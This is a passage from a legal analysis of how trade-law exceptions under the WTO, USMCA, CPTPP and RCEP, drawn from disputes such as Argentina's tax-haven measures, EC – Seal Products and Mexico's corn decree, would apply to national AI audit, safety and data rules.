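| Did the measures satisfy the chapeau? | No | Neither side appealed |

Once the Appellate Body had reversed the finding of a breach, Argentina no longer needed an exception. The Appellate Body still reviewed the findings on design and necessity at length and left them standing, but it never considered the chapeau. Later accounts are imprecise about this. Rangel writes that the Appellate Body did not assess the Article XIV defence, while METI lists the appeal as ending in "unjustifiable".

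White & Case called the decision extremely narrow in *WTO Appellate Body Report* (2016). That is fair as a comment on tax havens, but the passages on paragraph (c) are useful to any government that wants to rely on it. WTO members adopted the Appellate Body's report on 9 May 2016, according to *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* (Delimatsis and Hoekman, 2018). A CPTPP panel interpreting the same paragraph would therefore have to consider the ruling, although it could note that the outcome did not depend on those passages.

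### Can an AI audit enforce another law?

Paragraph (c) best suits an audit that checks compliance with a duty that would exist without the audit. Suppose one Canadian law forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of their race or sex, and another requires an audit of any AI system that screens applicants. An employer who uses a biased system breaks the first law whether or not anyone audits it. The audit gives officials information they would otherwise lack, much as Argentina's extra paperwork did. It also has to cover lawful systems, because nobody can identify the biased ones without testing them.

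A complainant might object that the anti-discrimination law binds the employer, while the audit burdens a foreign developer. The Argentine case suggests that this objection would not be enough to defeat the defence. Argentina's tax on payments to foreign lenders reduced those lenders' profits, but the panel still found that the tax helped enforce Argentine taxpayers' duties.

Consumer law could support a narrower audit. If a developer advertises that its system reads X-rays with 95% accuracy, a law against false advertising gives officials a reason to check the figure. The Argentine panel read "deceptive and fraudulent practices" broadly, according to *WTO Panel Report on Argentine “Sanctions” Against Panama Tax Haven* (2015), a commentary published soon after the ruling. But even under a broad reading, the need to check advertised accuracy would not justify inspecting everything the system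 can do.

Safety audits are harder to fit under the paragraph, even though it mentions safety. If an AI safety act required only that advanced models pass an audit before sale, the audit requirement would be the law itself, with no separate obligation to enforce. If the act also forbade developers to release a model that gives usable instructions for making a biological weapon, the audit would check compliance with a definite rule. Both provisions could probably be in the same act, as they were in Argentina, provided that the prohibition was itself consistent with the treaty. A general duty to make AI "safe" would be a weaker basis for the defence, because a panel could not easily tell what it required.

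A panel would probably accept the hiring and advertising audits as enforcement measures. The freestanding safety audit would more likely have to rely on health or public-order grounds. All three would still have to pass the necessity test and satisfy the chapeau.

### How a panel applies the chapeau

A measure that meets the conditions of paragraph (c) is only provisionally justified. The respondent must also prove that the measure meets the chapeau's conditions on discrimination and disguised trade restrictions. The Appellate Body placed this burden on the respondent in its first case, a 1996 dispute over American petrol standards. Rangel objects that a government that has already shown its policy to be necessary should not have to prove a negative, and argues that the complainant should have to prove discrimination instead. A practical argument for the present rule is that the respondent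 usually knows best why it treats one country differently from another.

A panel first looks for discrimination between foreign countries, or between a foreign country and the respondent. Different treatment is the usual evidence, but identical treatment can also be discriminatory if it ignores relevant differences between countries.

The panel then compares conditions in the countries concerned. The GATT forbids unjustified discrimination between countries where "the same conditions" prevail, and the GATS uses the phrase "like conditions". No two countries are identical, so only differences that relate to the measure's aim or to the duty it breaches are relevant. For a tax-transparency rule, it matters whether a country shares tax information. For an AI safety test, it could matter whether a regulator in the developer's home country has already tested the system reliably, but not whether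 that country is a military ally. A respondent that claims a relevant difference has to prove it.

If conditions are alike, the panel asks why the respondent treats the countries differently. The most important question is usually whether the reason is connected with the policy aim that justified the measure. A panel cannot simply repeat its earlier finding of a breach, because then the exception could never excuse a discriminatory measure. The bar on disguised restrictions is a separate ground that covers protectionism hidden behind a respectable aim, but the same facts are often relevant to both.

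Argentina's defence failed because of how it compiled its list. *Argentinian financial, taxation measures held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2015) reports that Argentina had treated Panama as cooperative since 1 January 2014, after the dispute began. Yet Panama had still not agreed to share tax information, so Argentina was treating it better than other WTO members, such as Hong Kong, for no reason connected with tax transparency. The panel ruled for Panama because of this favourable treatment. *Panama Appeals the Argentina* (2015) remarked that the finding implied Argentina could comply by making its measures more restrictive, which was not what Panama wanted.

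A list of trusted countries whose AI developers need no safety audit would carry the same risk. If the government added one country to help close a trade deal, any country left off could challenge the list by citing that addition, even if all the others were listed because their testing was equivalent.

### The European seal ban

In 2009 the EU banned the import and sale of seal products in response to public concern about cruelty in seal hunting. It made exceptions, most notably for products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Canada and Norway complained, and in EC – Seal Products (2014) the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals but rejected the defence under the chapeau.

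The EU justified the ban by the welfare of seals, but seals can suffer in indigenous hunts too. The EU explained that it made the exception to spare vulnerable communities the harm that the ban would cause them. This was a serious reason, but it concerned the welfare of people, not seals. The Appellate Body also found that the exception's conditions were loose enough that hunts with a commercial character might qualify, and that the EU had done more to help Inuit in Greenland use it than to help Inuit in Canada.

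Rangel cites the case as evidence that WTO tribunals ignore how legislatures work, since lawmakers often have to make concessions to minorities or regions to pass a law. He discusses a "predominant motive test", proposed by academic critics, which would allow a measure if its main purpose was permitted. That test would have protected the Inuit exception, which was not a protectionist favour. But it would also let a government add an exemption for its favourite companies to a genuine safety law and defend the whole law by its main purpose.

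The EU was able to keep the ban. In 2015 it removed a separate exception for hunts conducted to manage marine resources and required indigenous hunts to have due regard to animal welfare. Products from these indigenous hunts could still enter under the tighter conditions.

An AI law might exempt small companies from audits to help them grow. If most of those companies were domestic, a complainant could argue that the exemption served industrial policy rather than safety. An exemption for systems with limited capabilities, whoever made them, would be much easier to defend because it would be based on risk.

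### Shrimp and tuna: measures that passed after repair

In two disputes involving the GATT exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, the United States lost under the chapeau, changed its rules and then won.

The first was over an American ban on imports of shrimp caught without a device that lets sea turtles escape from nets. American boats had to use the same device. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was related to conservation, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. It had negotiated seriously with some affected countries but not others. It also expected exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, even where a different one might suit local conditions.

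The United States revised its rules to accept foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness, and it opened negotiations with countries around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia. Malaysia argued that this was not enough because the United States had to conclude an agreement before acting. In 2001 the Appellate Body rejected that argument because such a requirement would have let any country in the talks block the policy by refusing to sign. It found serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate sufficient. The gambling ruling later held that consultations cannot serve as an alternative measure under the necessity test, but unequal efforts to negotiate can still count against a government under the chapeau.

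The second dispute was over tuna labels. American law denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by deliberately setting nets around dolphins, a method Mexican boats used in the eastern Pacific. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled against the scheme under a separate WTO agreement on technical standards, because the rules dealt thoroughly with dangers to dolphins in the eastern Pacific but did much less about other fishing methods elsewhere. A revised version failed under the chapeau in 2015. The United States then matched its checks more closely to the risk in each fishery, and the Appellate Body accepted the scheme in 2018.

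These outcomes would help a government that accepts different forms of AI testing. It could require every developer to demonstrate the same level of safety but let foreign developers use their home regulators' methods if those methods worked as well. It could also demand more evidence for riskier systems if it could show the difference in risk.

According to METI, a government that cannot justify its measure under one of the listed grounds must revise it, while one that fails at the chapeau need only reconsider how it applies the measure. This distinction does not always hold, since the EU had to amend its seal legislation after failing at the chapeau. Even so, a government that loses at the chapeau can often keep its central policy.

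### How often the general exceptions succeed

Rangel counted 48 attempts to use the general exceptions in the GATT and the GATS over the WTO's first 26 years. Tribunals declined to examine the exception in eight of them, mostly because another WTO agreement on food safety or technical standards governed the dispute. The other forty went as follows:

| Stage | Attempts reaching it | Attempts lost there |
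|---|---|---|
| Does the measure fall within the listed ground? | 40 | 9 |
| Is it "necessary" for, or "related to", the aim? | 31 | 17 |
| Does it satisfy the chapeau? | 14 | 12 |

The two successes were the repaired shrimp and tuna measures.

Rangel counted each exception that a tribunal analysed separately as its own attempt, and he counted compliance rulings separately too, so one dispute can include several attempts. The twelve chapeau losses came from nine disputes. Three of the losses came from a single Indonesian case in which the panel went straight to the chapeau, and Rangel assumed for simplicity that those defences had passed the earlier stages. The shrimp and tuna disputes each appear once as a loss and once as a success.

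The count also leaves out EC – Asbestos, which concerned France's 1997 ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer. The panel found that the ban breached the GATT but that the health exception justified it. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel about the exception but decided the case on the ground that Canada had not established a breach. Rangel excludes the case because France did not need the exception. Including it would make three successes in 49 attempts, or about 6%, which barely changes the overall picture. But the case is the more relevant precedent for AI safety, because France satisfied both the necessity test and the chapeau on health grounds.

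METI's 2019 edition offers an alternative record, organised by ground. It lists seven disputes on public morals or public order, nine on health and eighteen on securing compliance with laws, with some listed under more than one ground. It marks only the asbestos panel's ruling as justified. No respondent in the eighteen compliance disputes obtained a final ruling that the exception excused a breach. Argentina came close to succeeding on the compliance ground, but its measures survived only because the Appellate Body reversed the finding of a breach.

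These figures do not measure a new AI law's chances. Governments choose which measures to challenge, and they have little reason to spend years on a case they expect to lose. Rangel also counts an exception only where the final tribunal found a breach, so his figures leave out rules that broke no duty and rules that nobody challenged. He reports that respondents lose about 91% of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling, compared with 96% of attempts to use the exceptions. With 48 attempts, that gap is two or three results.

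Rangel calculates that 61% of the defences that had to show a measure was "necessary" failed that test, compared with 37.5% of those that only had to show it was "related to" its aim. The two successful defences both relied on the easier "related to" test, in a conservation exception that the GATS does not contain. A government defending an AI rule under GATS Article XIV would have to meet the harder "necessary" test on every ground discussed here.

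Rangel also tested whether the ruling on Brazilian tyres had made necessity easier to prove. He found that the success rate fell from 40% (two of five attempts) before the ruling to 35% (six of seventeen, including three Indonesian defences that he assumed had passed) afterwards. The numbers are too small to show a trend, but they give no sign that panels became more lenient.

A loss does not necessarily end a policy either, as the seal, shrimp and tuna measures show. But defences have continued to fail. In 2024 Mexico lost its defence of a decree on genetically modified corn, and in 2026 the United States lost its defence of clean-energy tax credits.

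## Mexico's corn decree and the US clean-energy credits: evidence of risk and of purpose

Mexico lost the case over its corn decree largely because it had not properly assessed the danger it wanted to prevent. The United States lost the case over its clean-energy tax credits because a panel did not believe it had adopted them for the reason it gave. Both governments relied on GATT Article XX, the model for the exceptions in digital trade chapters, and in both cases the government's own documents were important evidence against it.

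### Mexico's decree

On 13 February 2023, Mexico's president issued a decree limiting the use of genetically engineered corn. It immediately banned such corn in tortillas and in masa, the dough for making them. For animal feed and industrial ingredients for human food, the president ordered a gradual replacement without setting a date, and told the food-safety agency to study the health risks and the country's food needs first. The agency could keep authorising these uses in the meantime. The decree's stated aims included protecting health, biodiversity, peasant communities and Mexico's culinary heritage.

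The United States took the decree to a USMCA panel in August 2023, and the panel issued its final report on 20 December 2024. The United States won all seven of its claims, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*. Most of the claims arose under the agreement's food-safety rules, which require a government to base its measures on relevant international standards or on a risk assessment. The ruling is only a partial guide to an AI case, because digital trade chapters contain no such requirement. A government does not breach a digital trade chapter merely by adopting an AI law without a formal risk assessment.

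Mexico argued that its people face unusual exposure to transgenic proteins and to glyphosate, a weedkiller, because they eat so much corn every day. It had therefore chosen a "zero risk" level of protection. The panel accepted that a government may aim for zero risk, but held that it must still assess the risk. The panel found that Mexico had offered a database of scientific material "without any analysis of their contents". The database did not identify the experts behind it, specify the hazards or estimate people's exposure. Mexico had also failed to examine the assessments its own regulators had relied on when they authorised engineered corn.

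The panel reasoned that without a risk assessment, Mexico could not show that it had based the decree on scientific principles, limited it to what was necessary or avoided restricting trade more than required. None of the clauses containing those duties mentions a risk assessment, so the panel arguably read the duty to assess risk into each of them. Its reasoning still makes some practical sense, because it is hard to fit a measure to a risk that nobody has described.

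Mexico also argued that it had not yet applied the gradual replacement. The panel disagreed, finding that the order "sends a powerful signal to the market" and might affect trade even without a deadline. It ruled against the decree even though Mexico imported record amounts of American corn in 2023 and 2024, during the case. The USMCA's digital chapter covers measures that affect trade by electronic means, so an AI law that ordered a regulator to phase out a type of foreign system at some future date could plausibly draw a complaint before any developer lost a customer.

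### Why Mexico's exceptions failed

The USMCA incorporates GATT Article XX for trade in goods and food safety. Mexico argued that its decree protected public morals and conserved native corn, and it invoked the rights of indigenous peoples, but none of these defences succeeded.

The panel did not decide whether Mexico's aims counted as public morals, because Mexico had not shown that its measures were necessary. The lack of a risk assessment again counted against Mexico, although Article XX does not require one. The panel also noted that Mexico had not restricted other non-native corn. Corn pollen travels on the wind, so a conventional hybrid from abroad can cross with native varieties just as a genetically engineered one can. If the aim was to keep native corn genetically intact, Mexico needed to explain why it restricted only genetically engineered corn.

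Both points fit poorly with the ruling on the European seal ban. The Appellate Body held that a panel did not have to identify a risk to the public's moral concerns, in a passage that *The Public Morals Exception After Seals* (2014) quotes and criticises. It also held that governments may set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns, as *There's No "Consistency" Requirement for Animal Welfare and Public Morals* (2014) points out. On that view, the EU could ban seal products without regulating slaughterhouses in the same way.

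The rulings are easier to reconcile if one separates moral judgements from factual claims. Europeans can find a method of killing seals repugnant without proving that it endangers anyone. Mexico claimed that engineered corn harmed health and contaminated native crops, and evidence can support or undermine those claims. The Appellate Body was also considering whether the seal ban aimed to protect morals at all, while the corn panel was considering whether Mexico's measures were necessary. A government may be free to leave a similar problem alone, but doing so can still suggest that its restriction contributes little to its aim.

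The same distinction would affect AI rules. A ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent could rest mainly on a moral judgement, but a ban on systems that help users make weapons would need evidence that the systems actually give such help, even if the government called the rule a moral one.

The decree also referred to "self-sufficiency" in corn, and the panel read this as a sign of a disguised restriction on trade. Growing more corn at home is an economic goal, and keeping out foreign corn serves it whether or not that corn is dangerous. But the panel accepted that Mexico was acting in good faith on genuine concerns, and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper risk assessment. In February 2025 Mexico declared the challenged provisions without effect, which the United States welcomed.

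### Precaution and scientific uncertainty

Mexico argued that it was entitled to act with caution while the science remained uncertain. The panel answered that precaution did not release Mexico from its duty to assess the risk. The WTO's Appellate Body had likewise held in 1998 that the precautionary principle does not override that duty, in EC – Hormones, a case about Europe's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. But it also told panels to bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act prudently where the damage to human health could be irreversible.

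Both the USMCA and the WTO's food-safety agreement allow a government to adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The government must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. In a 2003 dispute over Japanese limits on American apples, the Appellate Body held that uncertainty alone does not justify such a measure. The evidence must be too limited to allow an adequate assessment of the risk.

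Digital trade chapters neither require a risk assessment nor give a government the right to regulate provisionally while it gathers data. A government defending an AI rule therefore cannot lose for skipping an assessment, but under the general exceptions it has to use whatever evidence it has to prove that the rule is necessary.

The asbestos case is a better guide to how much scientific proof that might take, because it concerned the health exception and not the food-safety rules. The Appellate Body held that France did not have to quantify the risk, and that a government may rely in good faith on a scientific opinion "divergent" from the majority's if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A regulator could therefore act on the warnings of a minority of AI researchers if their work were serious.

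France had decades of medical evidence, whereas AI regulators often deal with systems that have existed for only a few months. A panel that accepts a minority opinion will still want to know what evidence supports it. Test results showing that a model can carry out a dangerous task would be more persuasive than a survey in which experts said they were worried. After the ruling on Brazilian tyres, a lack of past accidents would not decide the case. The later section on frontier safety mandates covers the evidence about catastrophic AI risk.

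### A moral defence of American steel

The second dispute was more about purpose than risk. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to clean-energy projects, with a bonus for those that used American materials. China challenged the bonus. As Galbraith and Wu (2026) explain in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, a project had to use only American structural steel and iron to qualify. A minimum share of its manufactured components also had to be American, starting at 40% and rising to 55%.

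The United States did not deny that these conditions broke WTO rules. It relied entirely on the public morals exception, arguing that the bonus protected Americans from Chinese conduct they considered wrong, including forced labour, theft of trade secrets, unfair competition and coercion. USTR's *Closing Statement of the United States* (2025) traced these morals to the Constitution and to laws ranging from the Sherman Act of 1890, on monopolies, to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021.

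In 2020 another panel heard a similar defence of American tariffs on Chinese goods. Using a method quoted in *Panel Report on Section 301 Tariffs Against China (DS543)* (2020), it asked whether the aim concerned public morals, whether the government had designed the measure to protect them, and whether the measure was necessary. It examined design and necessity together, whereas the tax-credits panel examined design first, found that the defence failed on that point, and did not go on to consider necessity or the chapeau.

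China accepted that norms against forced labour and theft qualified as public morals, and the panel agreed. The panel also accepted that a moral norm can have economic aspects. But the United States could not show a moral norm against everything it called unfair competition. Zhou notes in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* that the United States complained of a much broader range of Chinese conduct than American competition law prohibited. The United States also failed to define what its norm against coercion covered.

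China had submitted evidence that the United States itself used subsidies and executive orders to seek dominance in energy, semiconductors and AI. The panel thought this cast doubt on the claim that Americans held a general moral objection to such policies. Similarly, if a government banned foreign facial-recognition systems as an affront to human dignity while its own police used domestic ones, a panel would have reason to doubt that the public held that moral view.

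The panel then looked for evidence of the bonus's purpose. Neither the statute nor its regulations mentioned morals, but the panel did not treat that as decisive. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, reports that the panel also reviewed remarks by the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and members of the Senate. None had described the measures in moral terms. They had talked about energy security, supply chains and American manufacturing, and the panel found that their statements indicated purposes other than protecting morals.

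The structure of the bonus made the moral explanation harder to believe. A project built with Chinese steel still received the base credit and lost only the bonus. The panel concluded that the steel rule "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral disapprobation". The rule also excluded steel from Canada, Japan and the EU, which the United States had not accused of forced labour or theft. A project could meet the components rule with up to 45% of its components from China, and the panel saw no rational connection between that threshold and any moral aim.

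The choice of defence may have contributed to the loss. Naidu cites Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, who thought health or conservation would have been more plausible grounds. He believed the Trump administration did not want to defend its predecessor's climate policy. Health or conservation would have suited the base credits better than the bonus, since a wind turbine cuts emissions wherever its steel comes from. Still, a panel can consider only the defence that a respondent puts forward, and a government that opposed an AI law may one day have to defend it.

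### How closely should a panel examine purpose?

Linklaters' *My morals, your trade, our WTO*, a law firm's commentary, describes an easier version of the test, with a low threshold: a government need only show that its measure is "not incapable" of protecting public morals. A panel applying that standard asks whether the measure could protect public morals at all, and leaves the degree of protection to the necessity test.

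This standard mattered in Colombia – Textiles, a complaint by Panama. Colombia had imposed a 10% duty on imported textiles, clothing and footwear, plus a charge by weight or by the pair that was higher for goods with low declared prices. It argued that criminals laundered money by importing goods at artificially low prices, and that the higher charge would discourage them. The panel was unconvinced, because the decree did not mention money laundering and the statements Colombia offered as evidence of its intentions were made after the dispute began.

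Naidu treats the panel's scrutiny in that case as the model for the tax-credits ruling, but the Appellate Body reversed this part of the panel's report in 2016. The panel had found that the duty was not incapable of combating money laundering. The Appellate Body held that this finding showed enough of a relationship between the duty and its aim, so the panel should have gone on to consider whether the duty was necessary. It described the design step as not particularly demanding. Colombia still lost because it had not made clear how much the duty helped combat money laundering or how far it restricted trade.

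The tax-credits panel chose the closer examination. It required an "objective and independent assessment" of the measure's text, legislative history, structure and expected operation. It also followed the framework from a dispute over Turkey's requirement that foreign drug makers move production there or lose public reimbursement for their products. Turkey said that it was protecting patients' access to medicines, but in 2022 arbitrators upheld a finding that Turkey had not designed the requirement for that purpose.

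The easier test lets almost any government past the first step with an explanation it thought of after being sued. The stricter test requires a panel to decide what a legislature really wanted, although legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons. On these facts, the choice of test probably made little difference to the outcome. Even if the panel had accepted that a bonus for American steel might slightly reduce purchases linked to forced labour, the United States would still have had to explain why it also excluded Canadian steel and why its existing import ban aimed at forced labour was not enough.

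A government defending an AI rule should argue for the easier test but prepare to meet the stricter one. The Colombian ruling has more formal weight in a CPTPP case because WTO members adopted it. The tax-credits report has not been adopted, and the United States appealed it on 23 February 2026, as Naidu records. The Daily Star's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies* reported the announcement the next day.

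The report cannot be adopted because there is no functioning Appellate Body to hear the appeal. The panel had recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026, but that deadline never took legal effect. According to Naidu, the case was still in this position in July 2026. Even so, other panels may find the reasoning persuasive.

Galbraith and Wu suggest that governments may now turn to the national security exception, which gives them more latitude. The United States had already prepared to do so in the same case, where China also challenged a tax credit for electric cars that excluded certain foreign suppliers. USTR (2025) argued that Congress had expressly based this exclusion on national security, but the panel never ruled on the argument because Congress ended the credit and China dropped the claim.

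### What a legislature should put on record

Suppose New Zealand wants independent experts to test companion chatbots, AI systems that imitate a friend or partner, before companies may offer them to children. Its parliament worries that some of these systems encourage self-harm. Assume the testing rule breaches a trade duty, so New Zealand needs an exception.

The act should state this aim in terms that match one of the available grounds, here the protection of human life or health. A broad aim such as "trustworthy AI" would leave a panel to work out which harm parliament meant to prevent. Ministers should give the same reason when they introduce the bill, because a panel may read their speeches as well as the statute and will give little weight to an explanation that first appears after a complaint.

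Before the vote, officials should publish an assessment of the danger. It should describe how a chatbot can encourage self-harm, how many children use such systems, what tests and reported incidents have shown, and why testing before release would help. It should also address contrary evidence, including any earlier government finding that the systems were safe. Officials need to explain what the studies establish about the risk, because collecting them in a database, as Mexico did, is not enough. Where the evidence is weak, they could say so and set a date to review it. No digital trade chapter requires such an assessment, but it would give New Zealand much of what it would need to prove necessity.

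Parliament should also explain each distinction the rule makes. It could justify limiting the rule to children if they are more vulnerable, and leaving out homework assistants if tests show that users rarely form attachments to them. It could not justify exempting New Zealand companies or small companies in this way, because their chatbots can harm a child just as badly. If parliament wanted to spare small companies the cost, it could pay for their tests, whether they are based in New Zealand or abroad, and keep the same safety standard.

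If New Zealand also wants to build up its own AI industry, it should do so through a separate law and keep phrases such as "technological self-sufficiency" out of the safety act and its supporting papers. Some economic phrases are less damaging than others. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists support for innovation among its purposes alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and foreign companies can innovate as well as European ones. A stated wish to replace foreign systems with local ones would be much harder to explain.

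Moving that wish to another document would not help if the testing rule still worked as industrial policy. If the act required every company to use a laboratory in Wellington, and ministers had promised it would create jobs there, a panel could find the promise in the parliamentary record. New Zealand would have a stronger defence if it accepted results from any laboratory that met its standard.

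## The CPTPP exceptions and the Waitangi Tribunal's review of them

Under the CPTPP, a government's defence depends on which duty its rule has breached. If New Zealand ordered companies to keep children's conversations with chatbots on local servers, it could rely on the exception for legitimate public policy in the articles on data and on the general exceptions. If it demanded the chatbots' source code before sale, it would have only the general exceptions and a few narrow limits in the source-code article.

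### The exception for rules on data

Article 14.11 of the CPTPP requires parties to allow data transfers, and Article 14.13 bans them from requiring local servers. Neither duty protects financial institutions. Both articles begin by recognising that each party may have "its own regulatory requirements". This recognition does not excuse a breach by itself, because the defence is in the third paragraph of each article.

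That paragraph allows a measure that breaches the duty if its purpose is "to achieve a legitimate public policy objective" and it meets two conditions. First, the government may not apply the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Second, the measure may not restrict transfers of information (Article 14.11) or the use or location of servers (Article 14.13) to an extent "greater than are required to achieve the objective".

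Mitchell and Samlidis (2024) give the fullest reading of these words in *Protecting Policy Space for Indigenous Data Sovereignty Under International Digital Trade Law*, and argue that the exception leaves governments ample room. Mitchell had earlier been the New Zealand government's expert witness on this chapter, although the article gives both scholars' personal views.

### What counts as a legitimate objective

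The CPTPP does not define "legitimate". The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product standards and labels, uses the same word but gives examples, including national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety and the environment. A panel might consult that list but would have little reason to treat it as complete, because the list is open-ended. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a finding that telling shoppers where their meat came from was a legitimate objective, although the list does not mention it.

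A complainant might instead argue that the word covers only the grounds in GATS Article XIV. But the CPTPP already imports those grounds through its general exceptions, so this reading would make the exception almost redundant, and treaty interpreters avoid such readings. Aims that the GATS does not name, such as fair competition or fundamental rights, are therefore much more likely to qualify under this exception.

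WTO adjudicators have interpreted a legitimate objective as one that is "lawful, justifiable, or proper", and have looked for support in the aims a treaty endorses elsewhere. Mitchell and Samlidis apply this method to the CPTPP's preamble, which mentions cultural identity and diversity, environmental protection, Indigenous rights, traditional knowledge and the right to regulate in the public interest. They think protecting domestic companies from competition would probably not qualify, because it contradicts the agreement's purpose.

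The negotiators finished most of this text in 2015, before today's AI systems existed. Mitchell and Samlidis argue that the exception still covers concerns nobody foresaw. The parties used the word "existing" where they wanted a provision to apply only to circumstances at the time the agreement took effect, and this exception does not contain that word. In the dispute over shrimp and sea turtles, the Appellate Body also held that the meaning of "natural resources" could change over time. This reading seems right for such a general phrase. Under it, a government could restrict data transfers because AI models sometimes reproduce personal records from their training data, without having to show that the negotiators had this danger in mind.

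### Discrimination and disguised restrictions

According to Mitchell and Samlidis, the condition on discrimination replicates the chapeau of the WTO exceptions. The wording is close, but the CPTPP's data articles omit the GATS chapeau's phrase "between countries where like conditions prevail". A complainant could argue that the shorter clause also covers discrimination between companies, wherever they come from. The respondent would answer that a panel must still consider relevant differences, because they can justify unequal treatment. A panel would probably look for a connection between the unequal treatment and the policy aim, as WTO tribunals do.

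Mitchell and Samlidis illustrate this with a ban on sending sensitive Indigenous information abroad. Companies that can process the information locally would gain an advantage over those that cannot, but that advantage follows naturally from the ban's aim. If the government also barred foreign-owned companies in the country from handling the information, even when it stayed there, the extra ban would probably fail this condition because it would do nothing to stop transfers abroad.

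### Is "required" as strict as "necessary"?

The general exceptions use the word "necessary", while the data articles use "required". Mitchell and Samlidis think the difference is deliberate and gives regulators more latitude. Their best evidence comes from the WTO's food-safety agreement, under which measures must be no more trade-restrictive "than required". Under a footnote to that rule, a measure fails only if a reasonably available alternative would achieve the same protection and be "significantly" less restrictive. The CPTPP's own food-safety chapter takes a similar approach.

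The opposing argument starts from the same footnote, where the word "significantly" makes the food-safety rules lenient. The CPTPP's e-commerce chapter has no such footnote, although negotiators who wanted the same leniency for data could have copied it. Mitchell and Samlidis also cite a dictionary definition of "required" as something a person desires or seeks, which they think puts more emphasis on what the regulator wants. This is less persuasive because the treaty's phrase is "required to achieve the objective", so the standard is what is needed to achieve the objective.

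Both readings compare the measure with alternatives and let a government choose its own level of protection. They would differ only where an alternative was equally protective but slightly less restrictive. Suppose New Zealand forbids hospitals to send patients' scans abroad for AI analysis, and Japan shows that New Zealand could safely allow a few transfers a year for emergency second opinions. The ban fails a strict necessity test because a milder rule would work equally well, but it could survive under the food-safety approach because such a small exemption would not make the rule significantly less restrictive.

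Article 14.11 also compares restrictions on transfers, not on trade in general. If New Zealand could protect patients equally well by letting scans go to foreign laboratories that pass an expensive inspection, that alternative would restrict transfers less than the ban, even if the inspection cost some foreign companies just as much. On a literal reading, the alternative would count against New Zealand, but a panel following WTO practice might also consider the cost of the inspection.

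Mitchell and Samlidis cite Australia's plain-packaging law for tobacco as an example of a government keeping its chosen level of protection. The complainants lost because they could not identify a less restrictive measure that would contribute as much to public health. The result is encouraging for regulators, but the case arose under a rule in the agreement on technical standards that places the burden of proof on the complainant. The CPTPP exception looks like an affirmative defence, so the respondent would first have to show that its measure meets the exception's requirements.

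In Mitchell and Samlidis's example of how the test could work for privacy, a government requires a DNA-tracing company to get a whole Indigenous group's consent before one member uses the service, because the results reveal information about relatives. A complainant could propose that representatives consent for the group, that members have a fixed period in which to object, or that users and companies sign enforceable promises of secrecy. Each alternative would burden the company less, but it would not provide equivalent protection if it made the release of data without the group's consent more likely.

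A panel would probably interpret "required" much like "necessary", with perhaps a little more deference. The open list of aims helps governments more than the choice of word does.

### How RCEP differs

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) lets the regulating government decide whether a measure is necessary. It also sets no separate limit on how far a measure may restrict transfers, as the texts collected by the NUS Centre for International Law show.

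| Agreement | Link between the measure and its aim | Limit on restricting transfers |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Adopted "to achieve" a legitimate objective | No greater than "required" |
| United States–Japan | "Necessary to achieve" a legitimate objective | No greater than "necessary" |
| RCEP | The government "considers" the measure necessary | None |

An RCEP government must still avoid arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. This condition does not apply to measures that a government considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, and the other parties may not dispute those measures. RCEP also excludes its e-commerce chapter from panel proceedings, so a government that misused the public policy exception would face diplomatic complaints but no ruling. The duty on transfers does not apply to Viet Nam, Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar until the start of 2027,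 and the last three may extend that period by three years.

The USMCA is stricter than the CPTPP on this point because it requires restrictions on data transfers to be "necessary" and leaves that decision open to review. Seven countries, including Japan, Australia and New Zealand, belong to both RCEP and the CPTPP, but RCEP's more lenient rule would not help them in a CPTPP case. If Australia restricted transfers of AI training data, it could decide for itself under RCEP that the restriction was necessary, but Japan could still challenge it before a CPTPP panel.

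### Source code has no such exception

Article 14.17, the CPTPP's source-code rule, has no exception for legitimate public policy objectives. Two other articles in the chapter do, so a panel would be unlikely to read one into Article 14.17. A government that wants to see source code must rely on the article's own limits or on the general exceptions.

The article covers only "mass-market software" and products containing it, but the chapter does not define the term. A chatbot that anyone can download is clearly mass-market, while a program written for a single bank is not. A general AI model that a developer adapts for each corporate customer is harder to classify. The developer would point out that the underlying model serves millions of people, and the government would answer that the version it wants to inspect has only one buyer.

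The article also excludes software "used for critical infrastructure", another undefined term. On almost any reading, this would exclude software that controls a power grid. The exclusion is less clear for software that has both critical and ordinary uses. If a power company uses the same AI model that students use for homework, a government might claim that the exclusion lets it demand the code from everyone who sells the model. A narrower reading would allow the demand only for the model's use in the power system, which would prevent the exclusion from making the rule ineffective.

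Because the CPTPP allows regulators to order changes to code, they may not need to inspect it. Suppose a regulator tests a hiring program with matched applications and finds that it rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The regulator could order the developer to correct the program without seeing the code. The later section on audits covers cases where the regulator needs the code to find the fault.

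The article also allows companies to agree in commercial contracts to provide code, and it does not affect requirements connected with patents. Mitchell and Samlidis note that the separate exclusion for government procurement lets a government check a cloud provider's code for security weaknesses before buying the service.

If none of these limits applies, Article 29.1 brings in paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) of GATS Article XIV for the whole e-commerce chapter. It does not mention the chapeau, but a respondent would have only a weak argument that the chapeau does not apply, because the paragraphs are fragments of a sentence that the chapeau begins. Mitchell and Samlidis treat the chapeau as part of the test.

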